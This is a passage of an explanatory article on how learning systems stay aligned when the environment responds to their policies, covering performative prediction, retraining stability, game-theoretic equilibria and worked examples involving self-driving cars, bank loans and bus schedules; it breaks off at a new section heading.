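# Alignment of Learning Agents in Environments That Respond to Their Policies

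## What does it mean for an environment to respond to a policy?

A learning system is a program that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data. Banks use such programs to decide on loans, video sites use them to choose what to show next, and car makers use them to drive. These systems change their surroundings. Loan applicants rewrite their applications to suit the bank's model, viewers' tastes drift with what they watch, and other motorists get used to the car. The system then learns from data that the changed surroundings produce. The study of alignment in responsive environments is about whether a system keeps doing what people want as this process repeats, and it uses tools from control theory, the theory of dynamical systems and game theory.

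"Aligned" here means that a system's behaviour and its long-run effects match what people want. The long-run effects are the hard part because they depend on how everyone else responds.

### The fixed world of the standard model

The usual starting point for the theory of learning by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s (for a car, its position and the traffic nearby), actions a (brake, change lane), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the state that comes next, and a reward R(s, a), which is a number for how good the step was. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect:

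J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

With γ = 0.9, a policy that gets a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the transition function P and the reward function R do not depend on the policy π. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this the critical assumption, because reinforcement learning's convergence guarantees depend on it, as does the practice of evaluating a new policy on previously recorded data. Other road users can still react to a car's actions in an MDP. If the car brakes, the driver behind brakes too, but that driver is responding only to the current state and action, and would do the same regardless of how the car usually drives.

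### The cautious car

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give an example in which habits do matter. Suppose a self-driving car picks at random each morning between a careful and a more aggressive style of driving. Other drivers cannot tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better. The company then installs the careful style in every car. Other drivers now know, from reading about these cars or meeting them, that the cars rarely take risks, so they cut in front of them and deny them the right of way. Trips become much longer, and part of the safety gain disappears.

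The experiment correctly measured what careful actions do in traffic that has adapted to a half-careful policy, but the company needed to know how traffic would adapt to a fully careful one. An environment is responsive when its data, rewards or transitions depend on the deployed policy itself as well as on the individual actions taken. For transitions, this means P(s′ | s, a) becomes P_π(s′ | s, a).

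People do seem to behave like the drivers in the story. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, paid volunteers to steer a car over a one-lane bridge while a virtual self-driving car came the other way. Each of the 20 rounds paid 13 cents, less a cent for every two seconds taken. For 18 participants, the virtual car always backed off the bridge to avoid a collision, even when it had the right of way. For the other 37, a virtual car that had been forced back crossed slowly in the next round, which held the human's pay for that round to 2 cents. In both groups, about 85% of people forced the car back at least once. Those whose car never retaliated tended to keep doing so, while most of the others stopped after a few rounds. The retaliating car also honked, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the horn from that of the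 lost money, though participants' comments suggested that the money was the reason.

Evidence from real roads is more ambiguous. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyses 25,906 traffic scenes recorded by cars of the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Human drivers cut in front of the Waymo car 706 times, leaving a median gap of 7.58 metres. They cut in front of other human drivers 3,172 times, leaving a median gap of 9.57 metres. The difference was about the same among cars travelling at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% against 14.4%. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may have judged, correctly, that it brakes reliably. Either would be a response to the policy. But the Waymo car also keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which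 alone may make room for such manoeuvres. If so, part of the difference is an ordinary consequence of the car's actions, but researchers cannot determine how much from records of this kind.

### Four kinds of response

The appropriate mathematics depends on how quickly the environment responds and who is responding. In the simplest case, the response is immediate, and a given policy always produces the same distribution of data. Raab (2024), in the dissertation *Machine Learning and the Multiagent Alignment Problem*, writes this as D = S(θ), where θ is the deployed model's parameters and D is the resulting data distribution. This is the setting of performative prediction, the theory of forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. Commuters who check a traffic forecast and choose another road the same morning are an approximate example.

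The response is often delayed, and the present state of the environment depends on its previous state as well as on the policy, so that s_t = U(θ_t, s_{t−1}) for some rule U. Suppose that each month a tenth of the drivers who do not yet know that the car is timid find out. After one month 10% know, and after a year 72% do, so a one-month trial would miss most of the response. A bolder policy would not restore the old traffic at once either, since drivers would have to unlearn what they knew.

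Environments that contain other learning agents, such as a competitor's pricing program, pose a different difficulty. Each agent adjusts its policy to its own rewards, so its next move depends on what it has tried and the rewards it received. The natural model is a Markov game, which resembles an MDP except that several agents act, each with its own reward, and the transitions depend on all their actions together. Unlike in an MDP, the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others.

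Finally, some other agents know or predict the policy and can respond before seeing it in action. A driver may have read about the fleet, and a program may have access to the learning agent's source code or a copy it can run. Bell and colleagues' Newcomb-like decision processes cover this case by letting transitions and rewards depend directly on the policy. Different parties can respond to the same system in all four ways at once.

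### How an aligned system drifts out of alignment

The common way to align a model is to build what people want into its training. In Raab's notation, the designer minimises a loss L(θ, D) subject to V(θ, D) ≤ ε, where V measures how badly the model violates some standard and ε is the largest violation the designer will tolerate. For a bank, V might be the variance of loan approval rates across groups of applicants. This approach tacitly assumes that the distribution D does not change. If the model is trained on one distribution and then used on another, satisfying the constraint on the first does not guarantee satisfying it on the second.

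A bank might tolerate V up to 0.001 and use a model that approves half the applicants in each of two groups, so that V = 0. Members of one group then learn which entries on the form raise their chance of approval, and their approval rate climbs to 60%. The two rates now lie 0.05 on either side of their average, so V is 0.05² = 0.0025, well over the bank's limit, even though the model has not changed. A change in interest rates could have had the same effect, and banks know how to retrain after such a change. But when the model itself caused the shift, retraining produces a new model, which can cause another shift.

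### Best responses, equilibria and stability

Game theory has names for the outcomes where such a process can settle. The table recasts a standard classroom game as a driving example, with payoffs from Mehta's lecture *Stackelberg Eq. & Nash Bargaining*. The first number in each cell is the car's payoff, and the second is the other drivers'.

| | Drivers cut in | Drivers wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
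| **Car holds its line** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest score, given what the other side does. The drivers' best response is to cut in if the car yields and to wait if it holds its line. The car's best response is always to yield, which gets it 1 instead of 0 if the drivers cut in and 3 instead of 2 if they wait. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In this game's only equilibrium, the car yields, the drivers cut in, and each side gets 1.

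The result changes if one side can commit itself first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's best response. Bell and colleagues suggest the car company as leader and human drivers as followers. If the company commits its cars to not yielding, drivers wait and the car gets 2. Conitzer (2017), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a game of this kind to show that a leader can benefit from committing to an action that would be inferior if both sides moved at once. The leader can do better still by committing to a random policy. If the car yields just under half the time, drivers are still better off waiting, and the car's average payoff is almost 2.5. The drivers are then responding to a probability, which they could not learn from a single encounter with the car.

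A Stackelberg equilibrium is best for the leader but not necessarily good for anyone else. In Cooper and colleagues' bridge game, the car's Stackelberg strategy was always to take the bridge first, regardless of who had the right of way. The researchers deliberately chose a milder strategy.

Now suppose the company doesn't consider leading and just retrains the car on its records. At first the car holds its line, drivers wait, and the car earns 2. The engineers calculate that yielding to drivers who wait would have earned 3, so they retrain the car to yield. Drivers notice and start cutting in, and the car earns 1. Retraining again changes nothing, because yielding is also the best response to drivers who cut in. The process has reached a fixed point, a state that the updating rule leaves unchanged. The company's payoff has halved, even though it made only the change that its data supported.

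A fixed point is stable if the process returns to it after a small push. Bell and colleagues' paper contains a coordination game with both stable and unstable fixed points. Two parties who both follow habit *a* get 2 each, two who both follow habit *b* get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If a share q of the population follows *a*, that habit earns 2q on average and *b* earns 1 − q, so *a* earns more when q is above one third. The population is stable when everyone follows the same habit. It is also at a fixed point when exactly one third follow *a*, but any small push then moves it toward one habit or the other. The starting points that lead to a given fixed point form its basin of attraction. A new system that pushed the share following *a* from 40% down to 30% would move the population from one basin into the other, and everyone would end up with 1 instead of 2. Trivedi and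 colleagues call such a loss equilibrium selection risk, and point out that a system can cause it without taking any action that is misaligned in itself.

Game theory describes where parties with their own aims may settle. The theory of dynamical systems describes whether the process converges, cycles or shifts abruptly to another state, and from which starting points. Control theory deals with design, mainly of feedback laws, which are rules that set the next action from the measured state to keep a system where people want it.

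### From the Lucas critique to the deployment gap

Economists encountered this problem long before learning machines became a concern. In the early 1970s, governments judged their plans with econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the fitted parameters summarise how households and firms make decisions, and that those decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. When the government changes its rule, the parameters therefore change too.

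Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, and each unexpected point of inflation adds half a point of output. While inflation averages 2%, a year of 4% raises output by one point, so the trade-off looks dependable in the data. But a government that makes 4% the rule gets no lasting gain, because firms come to expect 4%. Lucas's remedy was to treat the behavioural parameters as a function of the policy rule, which is the same step as writing P_π for P. He also argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. The same is true of a good score on held-out test data. He did see some hope of forecasting people's response when a government announces a change of rule and people understand it.

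Raab's dissertation brought this concern to machine learning as a problem of alignment. Raab asks whether a system aligned by the current leading methods stays aligned as intelligent agents adapt to each other, whether designers can anticipate and use those agents' reactions, and how anyone can guarantee alignment when the environment is too complex to model or predict. Raab's answer to the first question is "it depends", and the dissertation works through cases in which the system does not stay aligned.

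Trivedi and colleagues make the broadest version of the case, arguing that AI developers train on fixed text, tune against frozen reward models and test on fixed benchmarks, then release the result among people, institutions and other algorithms that all adapt to it. They define the gap as J_train(π) − J_deploy(π), the value of a policy on historical data minus its value once others have responded. For the car that learned to yield, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. They add that optimisation can undermine itself, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason those others have to change it. Their proof of this assumes that the others' adaptations are large and harm the system that provoked them, but either assumption can fail. One of their examples is the finding that habitual users of satellite navigation form poorer mental maps, which may well be bad for the users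 but doesn't make the device any worse at guiding them.

Trivedi and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable enough system could predict the responses. They argue that there are no data on how people treat a system that has never existed, that people respond to predictions as well as to actions, and that an open society would not accept being steered by forecasts, even if the forecasts were right. The first two points show that prediction is hard, but not that it must fail. It might work in the case of Lucas's announced rules.

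In much of AI's work, the environment responds little to the policy. A protein does not fold differently because a model has predicted its shape. Trivedi and colleagues expect methods built for a fixed world to remain effective in narrow domains. Bell and colleagues think that most real situations respond only partly to the policy, since most of what surrounds a self-driving car reacts to what the car does and not to its policy. How much the theory matters in a given case therefore depends on sensitivity, a bound on how far the environment can move for each unit of change in the policy, which is zero for the protein.

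## If a learner retrains on data it has influenced, does it settle down?

If each round of retraining shifts the data again, the process may settle on one model, or it may never stop.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard form. In one of its examples, a bank charges higher interest to applicants it thinks likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. The paper's distribution map D(θ), which Raab writes as S(θ), maps the parameters of the deployed model to the distribution of data that results. It covers only responses that are immediate and do not depend on the past.

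If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, retraining follows the rule

θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t) = the θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ. It is then the best model for the data that it brings about itself, and retraining returns the same one. The self-driving car that yields to drivers who cut in because they expect it to yield is stable in this sense. (A stable model need not be performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest loss once the response is counted.)

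Sensitivity measures how strongly the data respond. The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every applicant reports an income 3 units higher, the distance is 3. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, ε measures how easily applicants can falsify the entries on their forms. Applicants want a low predicted risk, but changing an entry by an amount x lowers their utility by x²/(2ε). Their best response is to shift each entry they can alter by ε times the weight the model puts on it.

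### Why weak influence lets retraining settle

The main theorem requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. The slope at a distance r from the minimum is then at least γr. The loss must also be β-smooth, meaning that moving a data point by a distance r changes the slope by at most βr. (Perdomo and colleagues also assume smoothness in θ, which the argument below does not use.) For half the squared error, (y − θ)²/2, the slope is θ − y, so β and γ both equal 1.

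Let ρ = εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ρ is below 1, retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model.

To see why, imagine deploying θ in one town and θ′ in an identical one, then retraining in each. The data in the two towns differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. By smoothness, the average slope of the loss at any given model therefore differs between the towns by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Now consider the slopes at G(θ′), the second town's new model. On the second town's data the slope there is zero, because G(θ′) is the minimum. On the first town's data it is then at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. But the first town's minimum is at G(θ), so by strong convexity the slope at G(θ′) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. Putting the two bounds together and dividing by γ gives

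‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖

(If the minimum lies at the edge of the permitted models, its slope need not be zero, but the same inequality holds.)

Retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. This makes it a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining leads to a unique fixed point, the stable model. Reducing the distance to the stable model a thousandfold takes at most 10 rounds of retraining when ρ is 0.5, 66 when it is 0.9, and almost 700 when it is 0.99.

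### A forecast that moves its own outcome

Suppose the model is a single number, the forecast θ, and the average outcome is 1 + εθ. If the loss is half the squared error, retraining sets the next forecast to the average outcome, so G(θ) = 1 + εθ and ρ = |ε|. Each case in the table starts from a forecast of 0.

| ε | Successive forecasts | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … tending to 2 | 2 |
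| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, … tending to 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … without limit | none |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, … without limit | −2 |

The negative case resembles a forecast of heavy traffic that keeps some drivers at home. Successive forecasts are alternately too high and too low, but they still settle.

When ε is 1.5, a stable forecast (one that retraining leaves unchanged) exists at −2, but retraining moves nearby forecasts away from it. A forecast of −1.9 leads to −1.85, and one of −2.1 leads to −2.15. The fixed point is therefore unstable, like the population in which exactly a third follow one habit.

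Limiting the permitted forecasts keeps retraining from diverging, but the forecast it settles on can be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the set of models is closed and bounded and the loss is convex, some stable model exists for any finite sensitivity. If the forecast must lie between −10 and 10, the case with ε = 1.5 has three stable points, at −10, −2 and 10. Retraining from 0 climbs to 10 and stays there only because the developer permits nothing higher, even though outcomes now average 16.

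Low sensitivity does not make retraining converge if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ, where ε is the sensitivity. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that value makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

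### Adding curvature, and measuring ε

Since ρ = εβ/γ, a developer can lower it by raising γ through regularisation, which adds a penalty on large values of θ and is commonly used to keep models from fitting noise. In the example, a penalty of λθ²/2 changes the rule to G(θ) = (1 + εθ)/(1 + λ). With ε = 1.5 and λ = 1, the forecasts start at 0, 0.5, 0.875 and 1.16 and approach 2. The forecasts no longer grow without limit, but when the forecast is 2, the outcome averages 4.

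In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model and a fixed multiple of the prediction. For instance, the time people spend watching a video might reflect its quality plus a boost, because the platform promotes videos it expects people to watch. Hardt shows that with a large enough penalty of this kind, retraining converges to a rescaled copy of the model-independent part, even if the feedback is far stronger. The platform's predicted watch times would be wrong, but they would still rank the videos by quality.

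The ranking is sure to match quality only if the boost is the same for every video. In Hardt's more general version, each item has its own feedback strength ε, and the prediction converges to s/(1 + λ − ε), where s is the item's model-independent part. With λ = 1, a video with quality 1 and feedback 0.5 ends up with a score of 0.67, while one with quality 0.8 and feedback 1 ends up with 0.8, so the worse video ranks first.

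Hardt also shows how to find the stable point without waiting for convergence. In the runaway case, the first three forecasts are 0, 1 and 2.5. The second step is 1.5 times the first, so ε = 1.5, and the stable forecast must be 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2. This method works only if the response is linear and does not change over time.

Developers generally can't determine ε from a few deployments, because the bound must hold for every pair of models, including untried ones. Researchers have tried to make the bound easier to apply. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, let the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks, because very different parameters can give the same predictions. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, define sensitivity through the change in a model's prediction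 errors between two sets of induced data, which a developer can calculate. Their retraining converges when εC < 1, where C is the weight that the developer gives to errors relative to the penalty. The developer can therefore partly control whether the condition holds, but lowering C has the same drawback as raising λ, since it increases stability by making the model respond less to its data.

The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the data it has caused. But a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approved the loan. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show that retraining only on the observed cases can mislead the learner and undermine the guarantee of convergence. They propose training against the worst case within a confidence interval for the missing outcomes, using previously accepted applicants to narrow the interval.

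### Stable models that do not exist or that nobody can find

Now suppose the outcome is 0 if the forecast θ exceeds 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining moves the forecast to 1, which produces an outcome of 0. The forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no forecast is stable. The existence theorem does not apply because no finite ε is large enough. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.501 changes the outcome by 1, so ε would have to be at least 1,000, and smaller steps up from 0.5 would require even larger values.

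Jumps like this are common when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

If the sensitivity is finite but ρ is above 1, a stable model still exists within any closed and bounded set, as −2 did in the example, but ordinary retraining may miss it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1, so in general no efficient procedure for finding one is likely to exist.

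PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because a path through an enormous network has to end somewhere, but following the path may take impractically long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is one of the hardest problems in the class. If a problem is PPAD-hard, a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

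The proof encodes a hard problem in a response that looks mild. Let the model x be a list of numbers and the loss half the squared distance between x and the outcome. Take any continuous map T from the set of models to itself, and let the outcome be (1 − λ)x + λT(x) for some small λ. Retraining moves x to this outcome, so x is stable exactly when T(x) = x. If T stretches distances by at most a factor L, then ρ is at most 1 + λL, which is barely above 1 when λ is small. Finding stable models here is therefore as hard as finding fixed points of arbitrary maps, which is PPAD-hard.

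A small λ magnifies error, since an error of α in the stable model becomes an error of α/λ in the fixed point. The threshold for hardness therefore depends on the accuracy required. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for values of ρ up to 1 + α/0.0147, which is about 1.07 when α is 0.001, even if the response is linear. They also give a fast algorithm for a much thinner band just above 1, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt. In the worst case, any method that learns only by deploying models and retraining needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of parameters, and this result does not depend on any conjecture about PPAD.

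These results describe the worst case, and real populations do not design their behaviour to encode hard computational problems. Finding the stable point is easy when there is only one parameter, as in the forecasting example. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether it is hard in the ordinary setting where people change their features to get a favourable classification, but suspect it may be easier.

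### Mixtures that are stable under any response

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the learner randomise. In a mixture, the learner draws a model at random for each deployment, and people respond to the model drawn. A mixture is α-stable if, on the data it produces, no single model would have outperformed it by more than α on average.

To find a stable mixture of models, the learner runs a no-regret algorithm. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, even when an opponent sees each model before choosing the loss. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each data point to reduce the loss on that point, has this property for convex losses if the steps shrink at the right rate. Farina and Perdomo proved that drawing with equal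 probability from the T models the learner has used gives a mixture that is Regret_T/T-stable in expectation. The result holds for any distribution map, including discontinuous ones.

The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed rival θ*. In round t the learner settles on θ_t using past data, and only then does the world draw a data point z_t from D(θ_t). Let b_t be the amount by which the rival would have beaten the learner on that data point:

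b_t = ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ*)

Let a_t be the average of the same quantity over the whole of D(θ_t). Because the learner chose θ_t before z_t appeared, the expected value of b_t, given everything that had happened up to then, is a_t. The differences a_t − b_t therefore form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has an expected value of zero whatever the history. Their sum also has an expected value of zero, so the average of the a_t equals the average of the b_t in expectation. The average of the a_t is the rival's true advantage over the mixture, and the average of the b_t is at most Regret_T/T because the learner has low regret against every rival. The argument does not use any property of D.

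The guarantee improves as the number of rounds, T, grows. If the loss is strongly convex with γ = 1 and its slopes are no larger than 1, α is at most (1 + ln T)/(2T), or about 0.0005 after 10,000 rounds. If the loss is only convex and the set of models is 1 unit wide, α is at most 1.5/√T, or 0.015 after 10,000 rounds.

Retraining on only the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Under squared error, an equal mixture of those two models loses 1 every time, because each forecast brings about the opposite outcome. A constant forecast of 1/2 would have lost only 0.25 each time on the same data, which is 0.75 less than the mixture.

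Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method for this loss. Each forecast is now the average of all outcomes so far, so starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7. From the third forecast on, every other one is exactly 1/2, which produces an outcome of 1. The others approach 1/2 from above and produce an outcome of 0. An equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.51 has an average loss of 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the best single rival. Moving the second value closer to 0.5 can make this shortfall arbitrarily small, but never zero. If the two values are equal, the mixture becomes a single model that always produces an outcome of 1, and the shortfall jumps to 0.25.

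In practice, it helps to keep the old data. A learner that refits only to the latest batch may keep changing indefinitely in response to its own effects, while one that refits to the whole record ends up with a stable mixture of data if the loss is strongly convex.

The theorem rules out a lasting reason to change the model, but it does not rule out runaway feedback between forecasts and outcomes. When ε is 1.5 and forecasts must lie between −10 and 10, a learner that starts at 0 and retrains on all its data climbs to 10 within about 30 rounds. A long-run mixture then consists almost entirely of the forecast 10, with outcomes averaging 16. This mixture counts as stable because no permitted model does better on those data.

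The guarantee also depends on the loss being convex. A second paper from September 2026, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a case in which no mixture comes close to stability. The model forecasts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome always equals the forecast. The loss is 1 minus the squared distance between the two, so it is lower when the forecast is further from the outcome. Every mixture has a loss at least 1/4 higher than some rival's. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee does not directly cover the models that most large systems use.

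### Responses with memory

A distribution map cannot represent delayed responses. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) models them as a Markov decision process whose state is the current data distribution and whose action is the deployed model. In a version by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, which Farina and Perdomo restate, a fraction a of each round's data comes from the new response D(θ_t) and the remaining 1 − a comes from the previous distribution.

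Memory changes how fast retraining converges, and sometimes whether it converges. Let a = 0.1 in the forecasting example. With ε = 0.5, each retraining closes only 5% of the distance to the stable forecast, instead of half. With ε = 1.5, the forecasts still diverge, though more slowly. With ε = −1.5, the forecasts would swing more and more widely without memory, but with memory they converge because the slow response damps each overshoot.

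Retraining can also settle down more easily when some of the data comes from a source that the model does not affect. Lee and Zrnic (2026) study this case in *Partially Performative Prediction*. If half the data comes from such a source, retraining contracts by the factor ρ/2, so a response with ρ = 1.5 gives a factor of 0.75, and retraining settles down if the outside data stay fixed. If the outside data drift, the stable model drifts with them. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant multiple of the initial error plus the total distance that the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when the outside data change slowly, but it can do badly when they keep changing sharply.

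Farina and Perdomo's martingale argument holds with any kind of memory, because it needs only that the learner choose θ_t before seeing z_t. The conclusion is weaker, though, because it covers only the sequence of deployments that actually took place. On the data that appeared in that sequence, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss. Without memory, the learner can keep drawing from its mixture and expect the same data, but memory makes the data depend on the order of the deployments, so drawing the same models in a new order may produce different data.

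### Fewer deployments, and a single model again

No-regret learning can require an impractical number of deployments. For a convex loss, gradient descent needs about 1/α² deployments, which is a million when α is 0.001. Farina and Perdomo point out in their September paper that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

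Their alternative needs about d log(1/α) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and α = 0.001, that is roughly 70, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The learner deploys a model, gathers a batch of data and measures the average slope of the loss. It uses the slope to cut the space of models in two and discards the uphill side. It then deploys a model from the remaining part and cuts again. Once that part is small enough, the learner calculates offline how to weight the models it has already tried so that they form a stable mixture.

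Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when α is smaller than about 1/d. The method needs more deployments as the number of parameters grows, so it offers little for a model with billions of them. Gradient descent needs more deployments to reach high accuracy, but the number it needs does not depend on d.

Some organisations will not want to randomise. A bank may have trouble explaining to an applicant that the decision depended on which model it drew at random. Farina and Perdomo show that if ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex and smooth, the learner can replace the mixture with a single model whose parameters are the mixture's average. This requires a slightly stronger form of stability, stated in terms of slopes, which their method can achieve. The result holds even when ρ = 1, where plain retraining may fail.

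Suppose, for example, that a forecast of θ produces an outcome of 1 − θ, so that ρ = 1 and retraining from 0 alternates between 0 and 1. An equal mixture of the forecasts 0.4 and 0.6 is nearly stable, and its average, 0.5, produces an outcome of exactly 0.5. Replacing the mixture with its average fails in the case with the jump at 1/2. There, the average of 0.5 and 0.51 is 0.505, which produces an outcome of 0 every time, so the next retraining would move the forecast to 0.

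## Is the settled policy a good one?

A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. It can still have a high loss once people have responded to it. Even the model with the lowest loss may do things to people that they do not want, so it may not be the one they would choose.

To compare models, Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

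PR(θ) = the average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other permitted model has a lower performative risk. The parameters θ affect that risk through both the predictions and the data. Retraining adjusts the predictions but treats the data as fixed.

### A better forecast that retraining abandons

Suppose a bank forecasts the number of defaults per hundred loans. When its forecast is higher, it charges more interest, which causes more defaults. If the forecast is θ, defaults average 1 + 0.5θ. Defaults are also harmful in themselves, so the bank uses a loss of (y − θ)²/2 + 0.5y, where y is the number of defaults. The table leaves out the variance of random noise, which would add the same amount to every row.

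| Forecast | Average defaults | Loss from error | Loss from defaults | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal forecast is 1, but retraining settles at 2. On any fixed set of data, the term 0.5y is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't affect retraining. Raising its weight from 0.5 to 1 would move the optimum to 0 and leave the retrained forecast at 2. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this happens with any penalty that depends only on the data.

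Even if the bank started at the optimum, retraining would move it away. A forecast of 1 produces 1.5 defaults, so the optimal forecast looks too low on the data it produces. Retraining then raises the forecast to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) distinguishes two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning fits the model to current data, while steering moves the data to where the loss is lower. On the data that results from deploying a forecast of 2, that forecast has a loss of 1 and a forecast of 1 has a loss of 1.5, so the forecast of 1 is worse by 0.5 in terms of learning. But deploying the forecast of 1 reduces defaults from 2 to 1.5, which lowers its loss by 0.625, to 0.875.

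Anagnostides and colleagues note that, in game theory, a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and an optimal one to the choice of a Stackelberg leader. The self-driving car that yields is an example of a stable model. The company would earn more by committing its cars to holding their line, but it would have to stop retraining them in the ordinary way, because its data would keep favouring a car that yields.

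### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2L_zε/γ. Here ε is the sensitivity, γ is the curvature of the loss, and L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The result requires a strongly convex loss and a finite L_z, but it does not require retraining to converge.

To see why, let r be the distance between the two models. The stable model minimizes the loss on its own data, so the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γr²/2. But the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Moving the optimal model from the stable model's data to its own must therefore lower its loss by at least γr²/2. The two sets of data differ by at most εr, so the move can lower the loss by at most L_zεr. Hence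 γr²/2 ≤ L_zεr, which gives the bound. In the bank's case, r = 1 and the move lowers the loss by 0.625, more than the required 0.5.

The theorem is reassuring when people respond weakly and the loss is not very sensitive to the data. Otherwise its bound may be too loose to be useful. For example, if the bank limits its forecasts to between 0 and 2, L_z is 2.5 and the bound is also 2.5, which is wider than the range of forecasts.

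Miller and colleagues give an example in which the stable model is the worst one available. The same mathematics can describe a bus company that runs θ buses an hour and carries z passengers on each. In suitable units, fares bring in θz and the buses cost θ²/2 to run. More frequent buses attract more passengers, so z settles at 0.75θ. If the company treats the current z as fixed, its most profitable choice is to run z buses an hour, so it cuts service by a quarter each time it revises the schedule. Starting from 8 buses an hour, it cuts to 6 and then to 4.5, and its profit once ridership settles falls from 16 to 9 to about 5.1. The only stable schedule has no buses and earns nothing. If the company can run at most 10 buses an hour, its most profitable schedule is to run all 10, which earns 25.

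In this example ρ = 0.75, so retraining is sure to settle, but it settles on the worst choice.

The stable mixtures of Farina and Perdomo are not guaranteed to have low risk either. In the runaway case, the mixture ends up almost entirely at a forecast of 10. Half the squared error there is 18, the highest for any permitted forecast, whereas a forecast of −2 would have had no error.

### When dissatisfied users leave

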